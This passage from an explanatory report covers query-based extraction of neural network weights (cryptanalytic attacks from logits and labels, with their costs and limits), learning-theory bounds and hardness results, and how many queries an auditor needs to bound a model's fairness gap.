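Step 4 restores the simple geometry of the first layer. The surface on which a second-layer neuron switches is flat in the space of the first layer's outputs, although in the space of the original inputs it bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches.

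The investigator has less control over these deeper inputs. On average, half the neurons in the previous layer output zero at any given kink, so the investigator can't use that kink to find the weights the next layer gives them. Each kink therefore yields only part of a signature, and the investigator has to join the parts. If one kink gives a neuron's first two weights in the ratio 2 to −1, and another gives its second and third in the ratio 2 to 5, the three weights are in the ratio 2 : −1 : −2.5.

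Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Without extra precautions, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues solved this with a refinement step that doubles the number of correct binary digits in the recovered layers.

In a test, the attack copied a network with 100,480 parameters that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. This took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is about 30 queries per parameter, compared with one for a linear model.

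This network had only one hidden layer, however. The deepest network Carlini and colleagues copied had three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters. The obstacle was working out the signs, because the trick with P and Q requires a change that affects only one neuron in its layer. Deeper in a network, such a change often doesn't exist unless each layer is much narrower than the one before. Without one, they had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which means 1,024 combinations for ten neurons but about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

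### Finding the signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this exhaustive search with polynomial-time methods, in which the work grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each one. Their main method, the neuron wiggle, uses a small change in the input that affects the target neuron much more than the others in its layer. The investigator applies the change and its opposite at one of the neuron's kinks. The network's output usually moves less on the side where the neuron is off, because the neuron blocks its part of the change. Other neurons can hide this difference at any single kink, so the investigator combines the results from about 200 kinks.

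They tested this on a network that sorts the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The network had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores, but they supplied the correct signatures in advance instead of recovering them from queries.

Recovering the signatures was the harder part. According to *Navigating the Deep*, nobody had recovered them beyond the third layer, except in one network whose fourth layer was unusually narrow. In deeper layers, the equations often left some weights undetermined, and attackers could mistake kinks from later layers for kinks from the layer under attack. The paper presents remedies for both problems and the first complete polynomial-time attack that uses only queries. On networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, the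 attack recovered almost all the weights. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

All these attacks use the logits, the raw scores a network calculates for each category before converting them into probabilities.

### Recovering weights from labels

An investigator who sees only labels can follow the decision boundary but cannot measure slopes. The boundary is flat inside each linear region and usually bends where it crosses into another. In the small loan network, the income needed for approval rises by 12,500 with each missed payment, from 30,000 for an applicant with none to 80,000 for one with four. After that, it rises by 10,000 per missed payment. The boundary bends at four missed payments because neuron P switches off there.

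Neuron Q is on along the whole boundary, so the boundary has no bend that reveals it. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) states that its attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that does not help shape the decision boundary.

To find the other neurons' weights, the investigator measures the boundary's tilt on both sides of each bend. In the loan network, the boundary is $2x_1-2.5x_2-6=0$ on one side of the bend and $x_1-x_2-4=0$ on the other. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives $x_1-1.5x_2-2$, which is P's signature. But the investigator can recover each expression from labels only up to an unknown multiple, and so learns only that the signature is some combination of the two. If there are at least three inputs, a second bend from the same neuron generally determines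 the signature, because only one direction is a combination of the tilts at the first bend and also of the tilts at the second.

Recovering the weights this way takes many queries. For an image with 784 pixels, the investigator measures the boundary's tilt by changing one pixel at a time and searching for the boundary again. Measuring the tilt on both sides of one bend therefore takes almost 1,600 binary searches.

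The signs require a different test as well. Starting from a bend, the attack follows the boundary in two opposite directions and records how far it gets before a neuron in a later layer switches. On the side where the target neuron is on, its changes reach the later layers, so a later neuron usually switches sooner. Each bend counts as one vote, and the attack needs between 100 and 1,000 votes per neuron.

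The main experiment recovered all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, but it was a proof of concept with inside access. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program used the network's internals to find the bends, sort them by neuron and calculate the signatures. The 2024 paper estimates that a simple version of the sorting step would have taken weeks, because it compares up to a million bends in pairs.

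Chen and colleagues made the sorting much faster. If two bends come from the same neuron, the four tilts around them span three dimensions instead of four, which is quick to check. The original test compares a much larger set of vectors for each pair. Another of their methods estimates a signature from each bend separately and looks for estimates that are nearly parallel. For 2,000 bends, this method took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original test.

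They then recovered signatures from labels without inside access, on an MNIST classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons:

| Hidden layer | Neurons recovered, up to sign | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 64 | 21 million | 3 minutes |
| 2 | all 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |

They stopped early in the third layer because they needed only enough neurons for a comparison with the older method.

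Chen and colleagues also carried out the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring results. Because the weights repeat, the attack can combine information about them from bends at different positions. It recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for reading digits, in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries.

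### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim that labels are enough in polynomial time assumes that an investigator can find bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that this assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper. Some neurons, which they call persistent, are on for almost every input, and others, which they call dead, are off for almost every input.

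They trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was least often on and the one that was least often off. Both frequencies fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends they found for a neuron was roughly proportional to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of random inputs for which it is on. By this formula, a neuron that is off for one input in a million yields 250,000 times fewer bends than one that is off half the time. The number of queries needed to find bends for the most rarely on or rarely off neurons in a layer therefore grows exponentially with depth.

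Missing a dead neuron does little harm because it contributes to almost no outputs, but a persistent neuron contributes to almost all of them. Without a persistent neuron's weights, the investigator miscalculates what the next layer receives, which distorts every signature recovered from that layer. Ito and colleagues left out a single persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover neurons in the tenth. The error fell as they used more bends, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks.

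Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers the persistent neuron through the layer after it. Suppose a persistent neuron outputs $p = 2a-b+10$, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\max(0,\;3p-2q+1)$, where $q$ is the output of another neuron. Because the persistent neuron is always on, its ReLU has no effect, and the investigator can treat both steps as one:

$$\max(0,\;3(2a-b+10)-2q+1)=\max(0,\;6a-3b-2q+31)$$

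Unlike the persistent neuron, the later neuron switches, and its bends reveal the ratio 6 : −3 : −2. The first two numbers give the persistent neuron's weights, in the ratio 2 : −1. The copy omits the persistent neuron's ReLU and includes its bias in the later neuron's constant, 31.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the investigator recovers only mixtures of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the outputs while the neurons stay on. In one test network, the fourth layer had 13 persistent neurons, and the method recovered the correct set of mixtures almost exactly. Ito and colleagues assume that the investigator can locate bends without error, so they call their attack and the 2024 one "entirely theoretical".

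The copy may be wrong whenever a supposedly persistent neuron switches off or a supposedly dead one switches on. If there are $n$ such neurons and each misbehaves on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the copy is correct on at least a share $1-n\varepsilon$ of inputs. For 13 neurons and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, that is 99.9987%. As with a surrogate, the errors may all fall on one unusual group, for instance if a neuron in a lender's network switches off only for that group.

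### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026, the same three researchers reported the first complete label-only attack on trained networks with several hidden layers, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. An updated version of the 2024 paper had already demonstrated a complete attack, but on an artificial network whose specially constructed weights made the signs easier to find.

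The new method for finding signs needs no extra queries. The target neuron's weights contribute to the tilt of the decision boundary only when the neuron is on. The investigator therefore measures how closely the tilts on each side of many bends line up with the neuron's signature. The alignment varies more from bend to bend on the side where the neuron is on. The method also corrects for training's tendency to make many neurons point in similar directions.

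They first tested this step separately, on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 50 bends per neuron, it found the correct sign for 506 of the 510 neurons in the second to fifth layers that were neither dead nor persistent. The older method of following the boundary got 337 right using the same bends. They supplied exact values for the bends, the signatures and the earlier layers, so these results show how well the method works without measurement errors.

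The complete attack had to cope with such errors, and the networks were much narrower. Each had 784 inputs, ten output categories and 16 neurons in every hidden layer:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
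| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack used nearly all its queries to collect bends, about 265,000 per bend. The networks have about 14,000 parameters each, so it used roughly 400,000 queries per parameter for four hidden layers and 7.5 million for six. The 2020 attack needed only about 30 per parameter because it could use the network's numerical output and the network had a single hidden layer.

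The agreement figures come from 100,000 random inputs, with each pixel drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. These inputs look like static, and about half their pixel values are negative, which never happens in an ordinary image. The perfect score in the table means that, with 95% confidence, the copy disagrees with the original on less than 0.003% of such inputs (three divided by the number of tests). It does not measure agreement on images of digits or clothes, where the copy could fail as the copied spam tree did on realistic emails.

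The recovered weights are better evidence that the copies also work on real images. After adjusting for scale, every recovered signature was within about 10⁻⁵ of the true one. The attack missed three neurons in one of the six-layer networks and one in the other. Each missed neuron was active on at most 1% of the random inputs, but it might still be active on some real images, such as those of a particular kind of shoe.

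The experiment also does not resolve the objection about depth, because none of these networks had any persistent neurons. Chen and colleagues worked with layers four times as wide, but recovered signatures for only part of their network. No one has yet carried out a complete attack on a network with layers that wide.

### How far this is from deployed models

All these attacks assume a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and high-precision arithmetic, usually 64-bit. A real lender would restrict inputs, for example by rejecting an application with 0.1 missed payments. Many deployed networks use 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about three significant decimal digits, so rounding can erase the small differences that reveal a kink. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the existing attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it examines.

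The type of neuron matters even more. Carlini and colleagues described piecewise linearity as the only assumption fundamental to their 2020 attack. Many language models use smooth functions, which have no kinks to find. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) extends the approach to gated linear units, a component of many such models, but only for blocks that the investigator can query separately from the rest of the network.

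Even access to a network's internals does not guarantee a close copy. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) first estimated weights using the original network's gradients, hidden values and parameters, then trained the copy on labels. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies agreed with the originals on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs. The paper also compared ordinary ReLUs with leaky ones, which pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of blocking it. In the deepest hidden layer of its largest synthetic network, it recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with leaky ReLUs but none with ordinary ones.

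Price is another obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon about $0.10 per 1,000 queries in 2016. At that rate, the 2020 attack on the MNIST network would cost about $300, while the label-only attacks would cost about $530,000 for four hidden layers and $10.6 million for six. The networks in the label-only attacks are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters. A lender's network with a few dozen inputs could be much closer to them in size, and with fewer inputs, each tilt would take fewer queries to measure. But the investigator would still need a lender whose system accepts a fractional number of missed payments and answers millions of queries.

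## Why larger models take more queries

An investigator can recover the two-input loan formula with three queries, but Ito, Miura and Todo needed 106 billion to copy a network with six narrow hidden layers. The gap is partly because they saw only labels and partly because of their method. The rest would remain under any method, because a more flexible class of models leaves more possibilities to rule out.

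### Counting the models still possible

Suppose a lender's model reads 20 yes-or-no inputs and returns only "approve" or "refuse". The investigator starts with a set of rules the model might follow, and each answer eliminates the rules that predicted the opposite. In the worst case, a query eliminates at most half of them. If 70% of the remaining rules predict an approval and the model approves, the investigator gets rid of only 30%. Singling out one rule among $N$ can therefore take at least $\log_2 N$ answers:

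| What the investigator knows about the rule | Possible rules | Fewest answers that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| It uses at most 3 of the 20 inputs | 250,462 | 18 |
| It refuses anyone who meets every condition on a list | about 3.5 billion | 32 |
| Nothing | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | 1,048,576 |

The last row follows from the fact that 20 yes-or-no inputs have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. An unrestricted rule can treat each combination separately, so even after 1,048,575 of them have been queried, two rules remain possible, one that approves the last combination and one that refuses it. Each additional input doubles the number of queries needed.

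Scores do not reduce the number of queries needed in this extreme case. A probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it can carry as much information as six or seven yes-or-no answers. But an unrestricted model could give any score to any combination, so the investigator would still have to query every combination.

Settling for an approximate copy hardly helps either. If the rule follows no pattern, the investigator's guesses about unqueried combinations are right half the time, so a copy that agrees with the model on 99% of combinations requires querying 98% of them.

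Knowing that the rule belongs to a smaller class changes this completely. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains the standard result. Suppose the investigator has $m$ randomly drawn applicants with the model's decisions, and picks any rule in a class $\mathcal{H}$ that fits them all. If the model's own rule is in the class, and

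$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule disagrees with the model on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of applicants from the same population. For lists of conditions on 20 inputs, about 2,500 decisions are enough for 99% agreement with 95% confidence. Finding a list that fits is also easy. The investigator starts with all 40 possible conditions and crosses out each one that some refused applicant fails to meet.

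The bound on the number of decisions needed to identify a model's rule grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, which is roughly the number of bits needed to tell them apart. If each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits, doubling the number of parameters doubles the bound.

For classes with infinitely many rules, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of capacity, replaces the logarithm. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on $n$ features it is $n+1$, so with 20 features it is 21, compared with 1,048,576 for unrestricted rules on 20 yes-or-no features.

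### A rule that applies to one combination

These counts are minimums, and the number of queries needed can be far higher. Suppose the lender refuses exactly one combination of the 20 inputs and approves all the others. There are 1,048,576 such rules, so 20 answers would be enough if each one halved the possibilities. But almost every query returns "approve", which eliminates only one rule. The chance that 10,000 random queries include the refused combination is about 1%, and no other choice of 10,000 queries does better.

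A rule with fewer conditions applies to more combinations and is much easier to find:

| Conditions in the rule | Share of combinations it covers | Random queries for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3,067 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 3.1 million |

The last figure exceeds the number of combinations because random queries sometimes repeat. An investigator who tried the combinations in order would need at most 1,048,575 queries.

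A copy that approves everyone agrees with this lender on 99.9999% of combinations, but the refused one might describe thousands of real applicants.

One past refusal can replace almost all of these queries. The investigator takes the refused applicant's record and changes one input at a time. If the decision switches to an approval, the original value was a condition of the rule; otherwise, the input does not matter. Twenty queries recover all the conditions, however many there are.

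### Membership and equivalence queries

In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Angluin set out a theory of learning from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner gets the model's answer on one input, as an investigator with label-only access does. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it matches the model on every input. If it doesn't, the learner receives a counterexample, an input on which the rule and the model differ.

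One equivalence query can replace many membership queries. For the lender that refuses one combination, the learner can propose "approve everyone". The only possible counterexample is the refused combination, so one equivalence query finds what could take a million membership queries to find.

In practice, nobody compares an investigator's proposed copy with the lender's model on every possible input. The closest substitute is the counterfactual service that Khouna, Ferry and Vidal assumed in their reconstruction of forests. An investigator can ask it for the nearest input in a box that gets a different decision, and so learn whether the model gives every input in the box the same decision.

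Servedio explains that a random test can replace an equivalence query if an approximate copy is enough. Any input on which the copy and the model disagree serves as the counterexample. But finding no disagreements in 300 random examples only limits the disagreement rate to about 1%, which doesn't rule out a one-in-a-million exception.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) describes another substitute, which replaces each equivalence query with membership queries on a fixed set of test inputs. To guarantee an exact answer, these inputs must distinguish the proposed rule from every other rule in the class. If each rule in the class refuses a single combination, the set would have to contain nearly all the combinations.

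The classical theory also assumes that counterexamples may be as unhelpful as possible. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the learner stop before identifying the rule exactly, which is closer to what an investigator with a limited budget would do.

### Simple rules with many inputs

Having many inputs is not a serious obstacle if only a few matter. Servedio describes a rule that uses 3 of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs. It returns the opposite of input 375 if input 1 is yes, and returns input 888 if input 1 is no.

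An investigator who has only random examples could check every set of three inputs to see whether it accounts for the answers, but there are about 166 million such sets. With chosen queries, a binary search works much better:

1. Send random inputs until two of them get different answers. They differ in about 500 places.
2. Change half of those places in the first input to match the second. Depending on the answer, the decision must switch either within this half or within the other.
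3. Keep halving. After about nine queries, a single change switches the decision, so that input matters.
4. Hold the inputs found so far at fixed values, vary the rest at random, and repeat the search whenever two answers differ.

Once the three inputs are known, eight more queries give the answer for each combination of their values. The whole process takes around 50 queries.

The method slows down at Step 4 when many inputs matter. If $k$ inputs matter, a remaining effect may appear in as few as one in $2^k$ random queries. The running time therefore grows as a fixed power of $n$, the total number of inputs, but exponentially in $k$. When all 20 inputs matter, the investigator may again have to search for a single combination.

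A decision tree can use many inputs and still be easy to copy if it has few leaves. In 1993, Kushilevitz and Mansour found an efficient method that writes the decision as a sum of simple patterns. Each input and each decision takes the value 1 or −1, and every rule has exactly one expansion of the form

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of inputs, and the coefficient $\hat f(S)$ measures how strongly the decision correlates with the product of the inputs in $S$. If −1 stands for "yes" and "present", the rule that outputs yes when exactly one of A and B is present has the expansion $x_A x_B$. The coefficient for the pair is 1, although neither input alone affects the decision on average.

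With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 coefficients, too many to estimate one by one. But their squares add up to 1, so only a few can be large. Kushilevitz and Mansour find those few by elimination. They divide the coefficients into two groups, those whose sets include the first input and those whose sets don't, and use queries to estimate the total of the squared coefficients in each group. They then drop any group whose total is negligible, divide the others by the second input, and so on. For a rule that outputs yes when an odd number of A, B and C are present, one group has the entire total at every stage. The search therefore estimates two totals for each of the 20 inputs, or 40 in all, and finds a three-way interaction that pairwise tests miss.

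This works only if the investigator chooses the queries, because estimating a group's total involves comparing pairs of applicants who match exactly on some inputs and differ at random on the others. Past records rarely contain such pairs.

For a tree with $s$ leaves, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most $s$, so the large coefficients are enough to make a close copy. Servedio compares running times for three classes. Each query takes at least one step, so the number of queries cannot exceed the running time.

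| Class of rules | Random examples only | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Uses $k$ of $n$ inputs | about $n^k$ | a fixed power of $n$ and $2^k$ |
| Decision tree with $s$ leaves | about $n^{\log s}$ | a fixed power of $n$, $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Says yes if any of $s$ lists of conditions holds | about $2^{n^{1/3}\log s}$ | a fixed power of $n$, $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |

The exponents in the middle column omit constants and smaller factors. In the lower two rows, the comparison makes chosen queries look somewhat better than they are, because the copies they produce are accurate only over inputs drawn evenly from all combinations, while the methods in the middle column work for any population of applicants.

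### Networks that no efficient method can copy

For richer classes, the obstacle can be computation rather than the number of queries. When the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded this theory in 1984, he pointed to pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers had just invented. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses, even if the tester chooses the queries.

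With a 128-bit key, there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. Slightly more than 128 yes-or-no answers would usually leave only one key that fits, but working out which key it is would take the investigator far too long.

No efficient method can produce a useful approximate copy either. Suppose one always reached 90% agreement. An investigator could apply it to an unknown function and check the copy on new inputs. Agreement would be about 90% if the function was pseudorandom, but only about 50% if its answers were real coin tosses, which nothing can predict. The method would then distinguish the two efficiently, which the definition of pseudorandom rules out.

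The same argument applies to any class of models that can compute pseudorandom functions. Servedio reports that Naor and Reingold showed five layers of majority gates are enough to compute them, if factoring certain large numbers is hard. A majority gate outputs yes when most of its inputs are yes, so it is a very simple kind of artificial neuron.

Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages, and each one gives an example of encrypted text with its correct decryption. If those examples were enough to learn the decryption rule, the encryption would not be secure.

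*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) extends such results to ReLU networks with numerical inputs. It proves that above some fixed number of layers, no efficient method can copy every network of moderate size. This holds even if the investigator chooses every input, sees the exact score, and needs the copy to be only roughly right on inputs drawn from a bell curve. An earlier method, which the paper cites, can efficiently copy any ReLU network with one hidden layer from chosen queries. In 2022, it was not known at what depth between these two results copying becomes hard.

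Choosing the queries matters even for networks with one hidden layer. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that these networks are hard to learn from random inputs when the outputs contain a small amount of random noise.

These theorems are compatible with cryptographers' polynomial-time attacks on networks with many layers. The attacks assume a well-behaved network, in which an investigator can find inputs that switch each neuron on or off, which is already difficult for persistent neurons. The theorems only require that some networks in the class are hard to copy, and the proofs construct those networks to hide a secret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a similar theorem does not show that practical networks cannot be learned.

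Another result by Chen, Gollakota and colleagues suggests that ordinary training rarely produces networks of this kind. They show that methods using only approximate averages over random examples cannot efficiently learn some networks with two hidden layers. These methods include a noisy version of gradient descent, the usual training procedure. If a lender's data followed a rule computed by one of these hard-to-learn networks, a network trained on that data would therefore probably fail to reproduce the rule. A trained network could still be hard to copy for other reasons.

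### Whether the assumptions still hold

Results about the number of queries need no unproved assumptions, but results about computation usually do. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a rule to fit any set of answers, and Servedio's formula would then guarantee a good copy. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and most of the theorems about networks assume something stronger:

| Result | Investigator's access | Unproved assumption |
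|---|---|---|
| Counting bounds and the rule for a single combination | chosen queries | none |
| Some networks with two hidden layers defeat methods based on averages | random examples | none |
| Some networks with two hidden layers defeat every efficient method | random examples | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| Five layers of majority gates defeat every efficient method | chosen queries, labels | factoring is hard |
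| ReLU networks of some fixed depth defeat every efficient method | chosen queries, scores | decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors is hard |

Learning with Errors is the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. The equations use clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit. Without the errors, this would be as easy as solving for the loan model's weights. Learning with Rounding is a similar problem that uses rounding instead of random errors. Decisional Diffie–Hellman concerns powers of numbers, also in clock arithmetic.

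Such assumptions can turn out to be false. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random logic puzzles. Other researchers soon disproved it, but Servedio notes that later work obtained similar results from assumptions that have held up better.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect factoring or Diffie–Hellman. They said the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

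A separate set of results from Anthropic in November concerned lattices, the grids of points whose geometry underlies Learning with Errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) identifies the main result as a faster quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, including some structured versions of Learning with Errors. The algorithm doesn't improve attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or quantum attacks on unstructured systems. Other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

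The ordinary, unstructured form of Learning with Errors therefore remains unbroken. The ReLU network theorem needs only one of its two assumptions, so it would still hold even if Diffie–Hellman were broken. The majority-gate result depends on factoring being hard and is less secure, particularly because a large quantum computer could factor efficiently.

### Auditing a model that could fit any answers

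A regulator may need only a single number, such as the gap between the approval rates of women and men, rather than a copy of the model. The model's capacity can still affect how many queries this takes, depending on how much certainty the regulator wants.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider all the models in a known class that agree with the answers an auditor has received so far. This set is called the version space. Its diameter is the largest difference in the approval gap between any two models in it:

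$$\text{diameter} = \max_{h,h'}\,|\mu(h)-\mu(h')|$$

Here $\mu$ is women's approval rate minus men's. It lies between −1 and 1, so the diameter is at most 2. An owner can make a model answer misleadingly, so the auditor wants a small diameter, which keeps $\mu$ within a narrow range across all models that fit the answers.

In an earlier paper that Godinot and colleagues build on, Yan and Zhang described the ideal way to choose queries. At each step, the auditor picks the query that would leave the fewest still to make if it got the less helpful answer, and stops when the diameter is small enough. But they also proved that computing this plan, or even approximating the number of queries it needs, is intractable in general.

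Godinot and colleagues prove that for a class that can fit any labelling of the inputs, planning is useless anyway. If the auditor has queried a share $s_w$ of the women and $s_m$ of the men, the diameter is

$$2-(s_w+s_m)$$

whichever individuals the auditor picked and whatever the model answered.

Suppose there are 300 women and 700 men. An auditor queries 30 women and 70 men, and the model approves half of each group, so the gap in the sample is zero. Since the class can fit any labelling, it contains a model that gives the same answers, approves the other 270 women and refuses the other 630 men. That model approves 95% of women and 5% of men, a gap of 90 percentage points. The class also contains a model that reverses the decisions for those 900 unqueried people, with a gap of −90 points. The diameter is therefore 1.8, which matches the formula.

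The proof relies on the fact that, whatever queries the auditor chooses, both extreme models remain possible on everyone else. The auditor learns nothing about one person from an answer about another, so earlier answers cannot help in choosing better queries. The diameter depends only on how many people the auditor queries from each group, so random sampling within each group works as well as any other strategy. To bring the diameter down to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group.

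The theorem applies to guarantees about the gap, not to estimates of it. If the model is fixed and gives auditors the same answers as everyone else, an auditor can use a random sample of 400 women and 400 men from a large population to estimate the gap to within about 7 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size.

Limiting the class makes guarantees possible again. Godinot and colleagues show this with dictionary models, which approve only inputs on a list of up to $m$ entries. Suppose the lender's model has a list of at most 50 people, and the same 100 queries find five of them. The other 45 approvals could all go to women, raising their approval rate by 15 percentage points, or all to men, raising theirs by 6.4 points. The diameter is therefore 0.21 instead of 1.8. With a list of up to 800 people, the model could approve or reject anyone outside the sample, and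 the diameter would return to 1.8.

An auditor who does not know the model's class must allow for every possible rule, so the discouraging formula applies even if the model is simple. Godinot and colleagues also extend the argument to classes that can fit any labelling of the audited inputs while staying accurate elsewhere. This extension is weaker because it gives only a lower limit on the diameter, so well-chosen queries could still help.

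To see where practical models fall, they tested 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons (linear classifiers trained in a different way), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees. They measured capacity by the Rademacher complexity, which shows how well a class can fit labels that come from coin tosses:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\,E_{\sigma}\left[\max_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

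The coin tosses $\sigma_i$ and the model's answers $h(x_i)$ are each 1 or −1. If the best model in the class typically matches 75% of the coin tosses, $R$ is 0.5. A class that can match any sequence of tosses has an $R$ of 1.

The auditor queried 10% of each dataset. On all three datasets, classes with higher capacity had larger diameters. For data on incomes and on students' exam results, the most flexible classes had diameters close to the maximum. The effect was smaller for the COMPAS data on reoffending, where no class had a capacity above 0.2. Linear models had very small diameters on the two larger datasets, but could be hard to audit on the dataset of 395 students, because even a simple model can fit a large part of so little data.

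The settings that predicted best on new data usually had low capacity. On the income and COMPAS data, their diameters were close to zero. This weakens the paper's broader claim that no one can do better than random sampling with the large models now in production. However, the settings that were hardest to audit were usually less accurate by under one percentage point, so an owner loses little accuracy by using one.

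Later work supports the idea that the number of queries needed depends on the variety of possible models, not their size. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, study how to sort models into two types using reference models whose type is known. In one test, they fine-tuned 100 versions of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, half of them on data that included political questions, then tried to identify that half from the models' answers. Queries about politics worked better than queries about unrelated topics, regardless of how many queries they used.

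Their theorem describes the ways in which the models can differ as $r$ separate directions. If a random query has probability $\rho_\ell$ of revealing nothing about direction $\ell$, then after $m$ queries the probability of failure is at most

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^{\,m}+\gamma(n)$$

where $\gamma(n)$ shrinks as the number $n$ of reference models grows. With three directions and a $\rho$ of 0.8 for each, 22 queries bring the first term below 2.5%. If the models could instead differ separately on each of 1,048,576 possible queries, the same guarantee would take about 18 million random queries. The theorem applies only to sorting models into types, which is much easier than recovering their rules.

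### What makes a black box weak

Bathaee defined a weak black box by what an investigator can learn from it. The theory of queries helps explain which properties of the model make this learning possible.

Having few inputs most reliably makes a model easy to recover, because the investigator can cover the whole range of inputs. If a score changes smoothly enough that ten values per input capture it, two inputs take 100 queries and six take a million. With 20 inputs the number is $10^{20}$, so smoothness alone no longer makes recovery practical.

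A model with many inputs can still be weakly opaque if its effects are sparse, meaning that few inputs matter or few of them interact. If the effects of 20 inputs add up, the investigator can measure the effects of ten values of each input with 181 queries, one for a starting point and nine for each input. But this works only if the investigator knows, or can check, that the effects add up, because the same 181 answers would fit a model with an exception for one rare combination.

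Being able to choose queries freely matters most when the relevant inputs are hidden among many others. There are 166 million possible sets of 3 inputs among 1,000, but with freely chosen queries the search for the right set took around 50 queries.

Finally, the answers need to be stable. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, asking five times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to 0.9%, but uses five times as many queries. Repetition does not help if the same query always gets the same wrong answer. And if the owner retrains the model halfway through, the earlier and later answers come from different models, and there may be no single rule that fits them all.

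Roughly ranking a model's inputs by their influence takes fewer queries than copying the model. A random sample of 1,000 applicants is enough to estimate how often randomizing an input changes the decision, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whatever the model's capacity. For 20 inputs, that takes 21,000 queries, including 1,000 for the unaltered applicants. But the ranking can be useless for predicting decisions. If the model is a pseudorandom function, changing any input reverses the decision about half the time, so all the inputs rank equally.

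## Language models that design the queries

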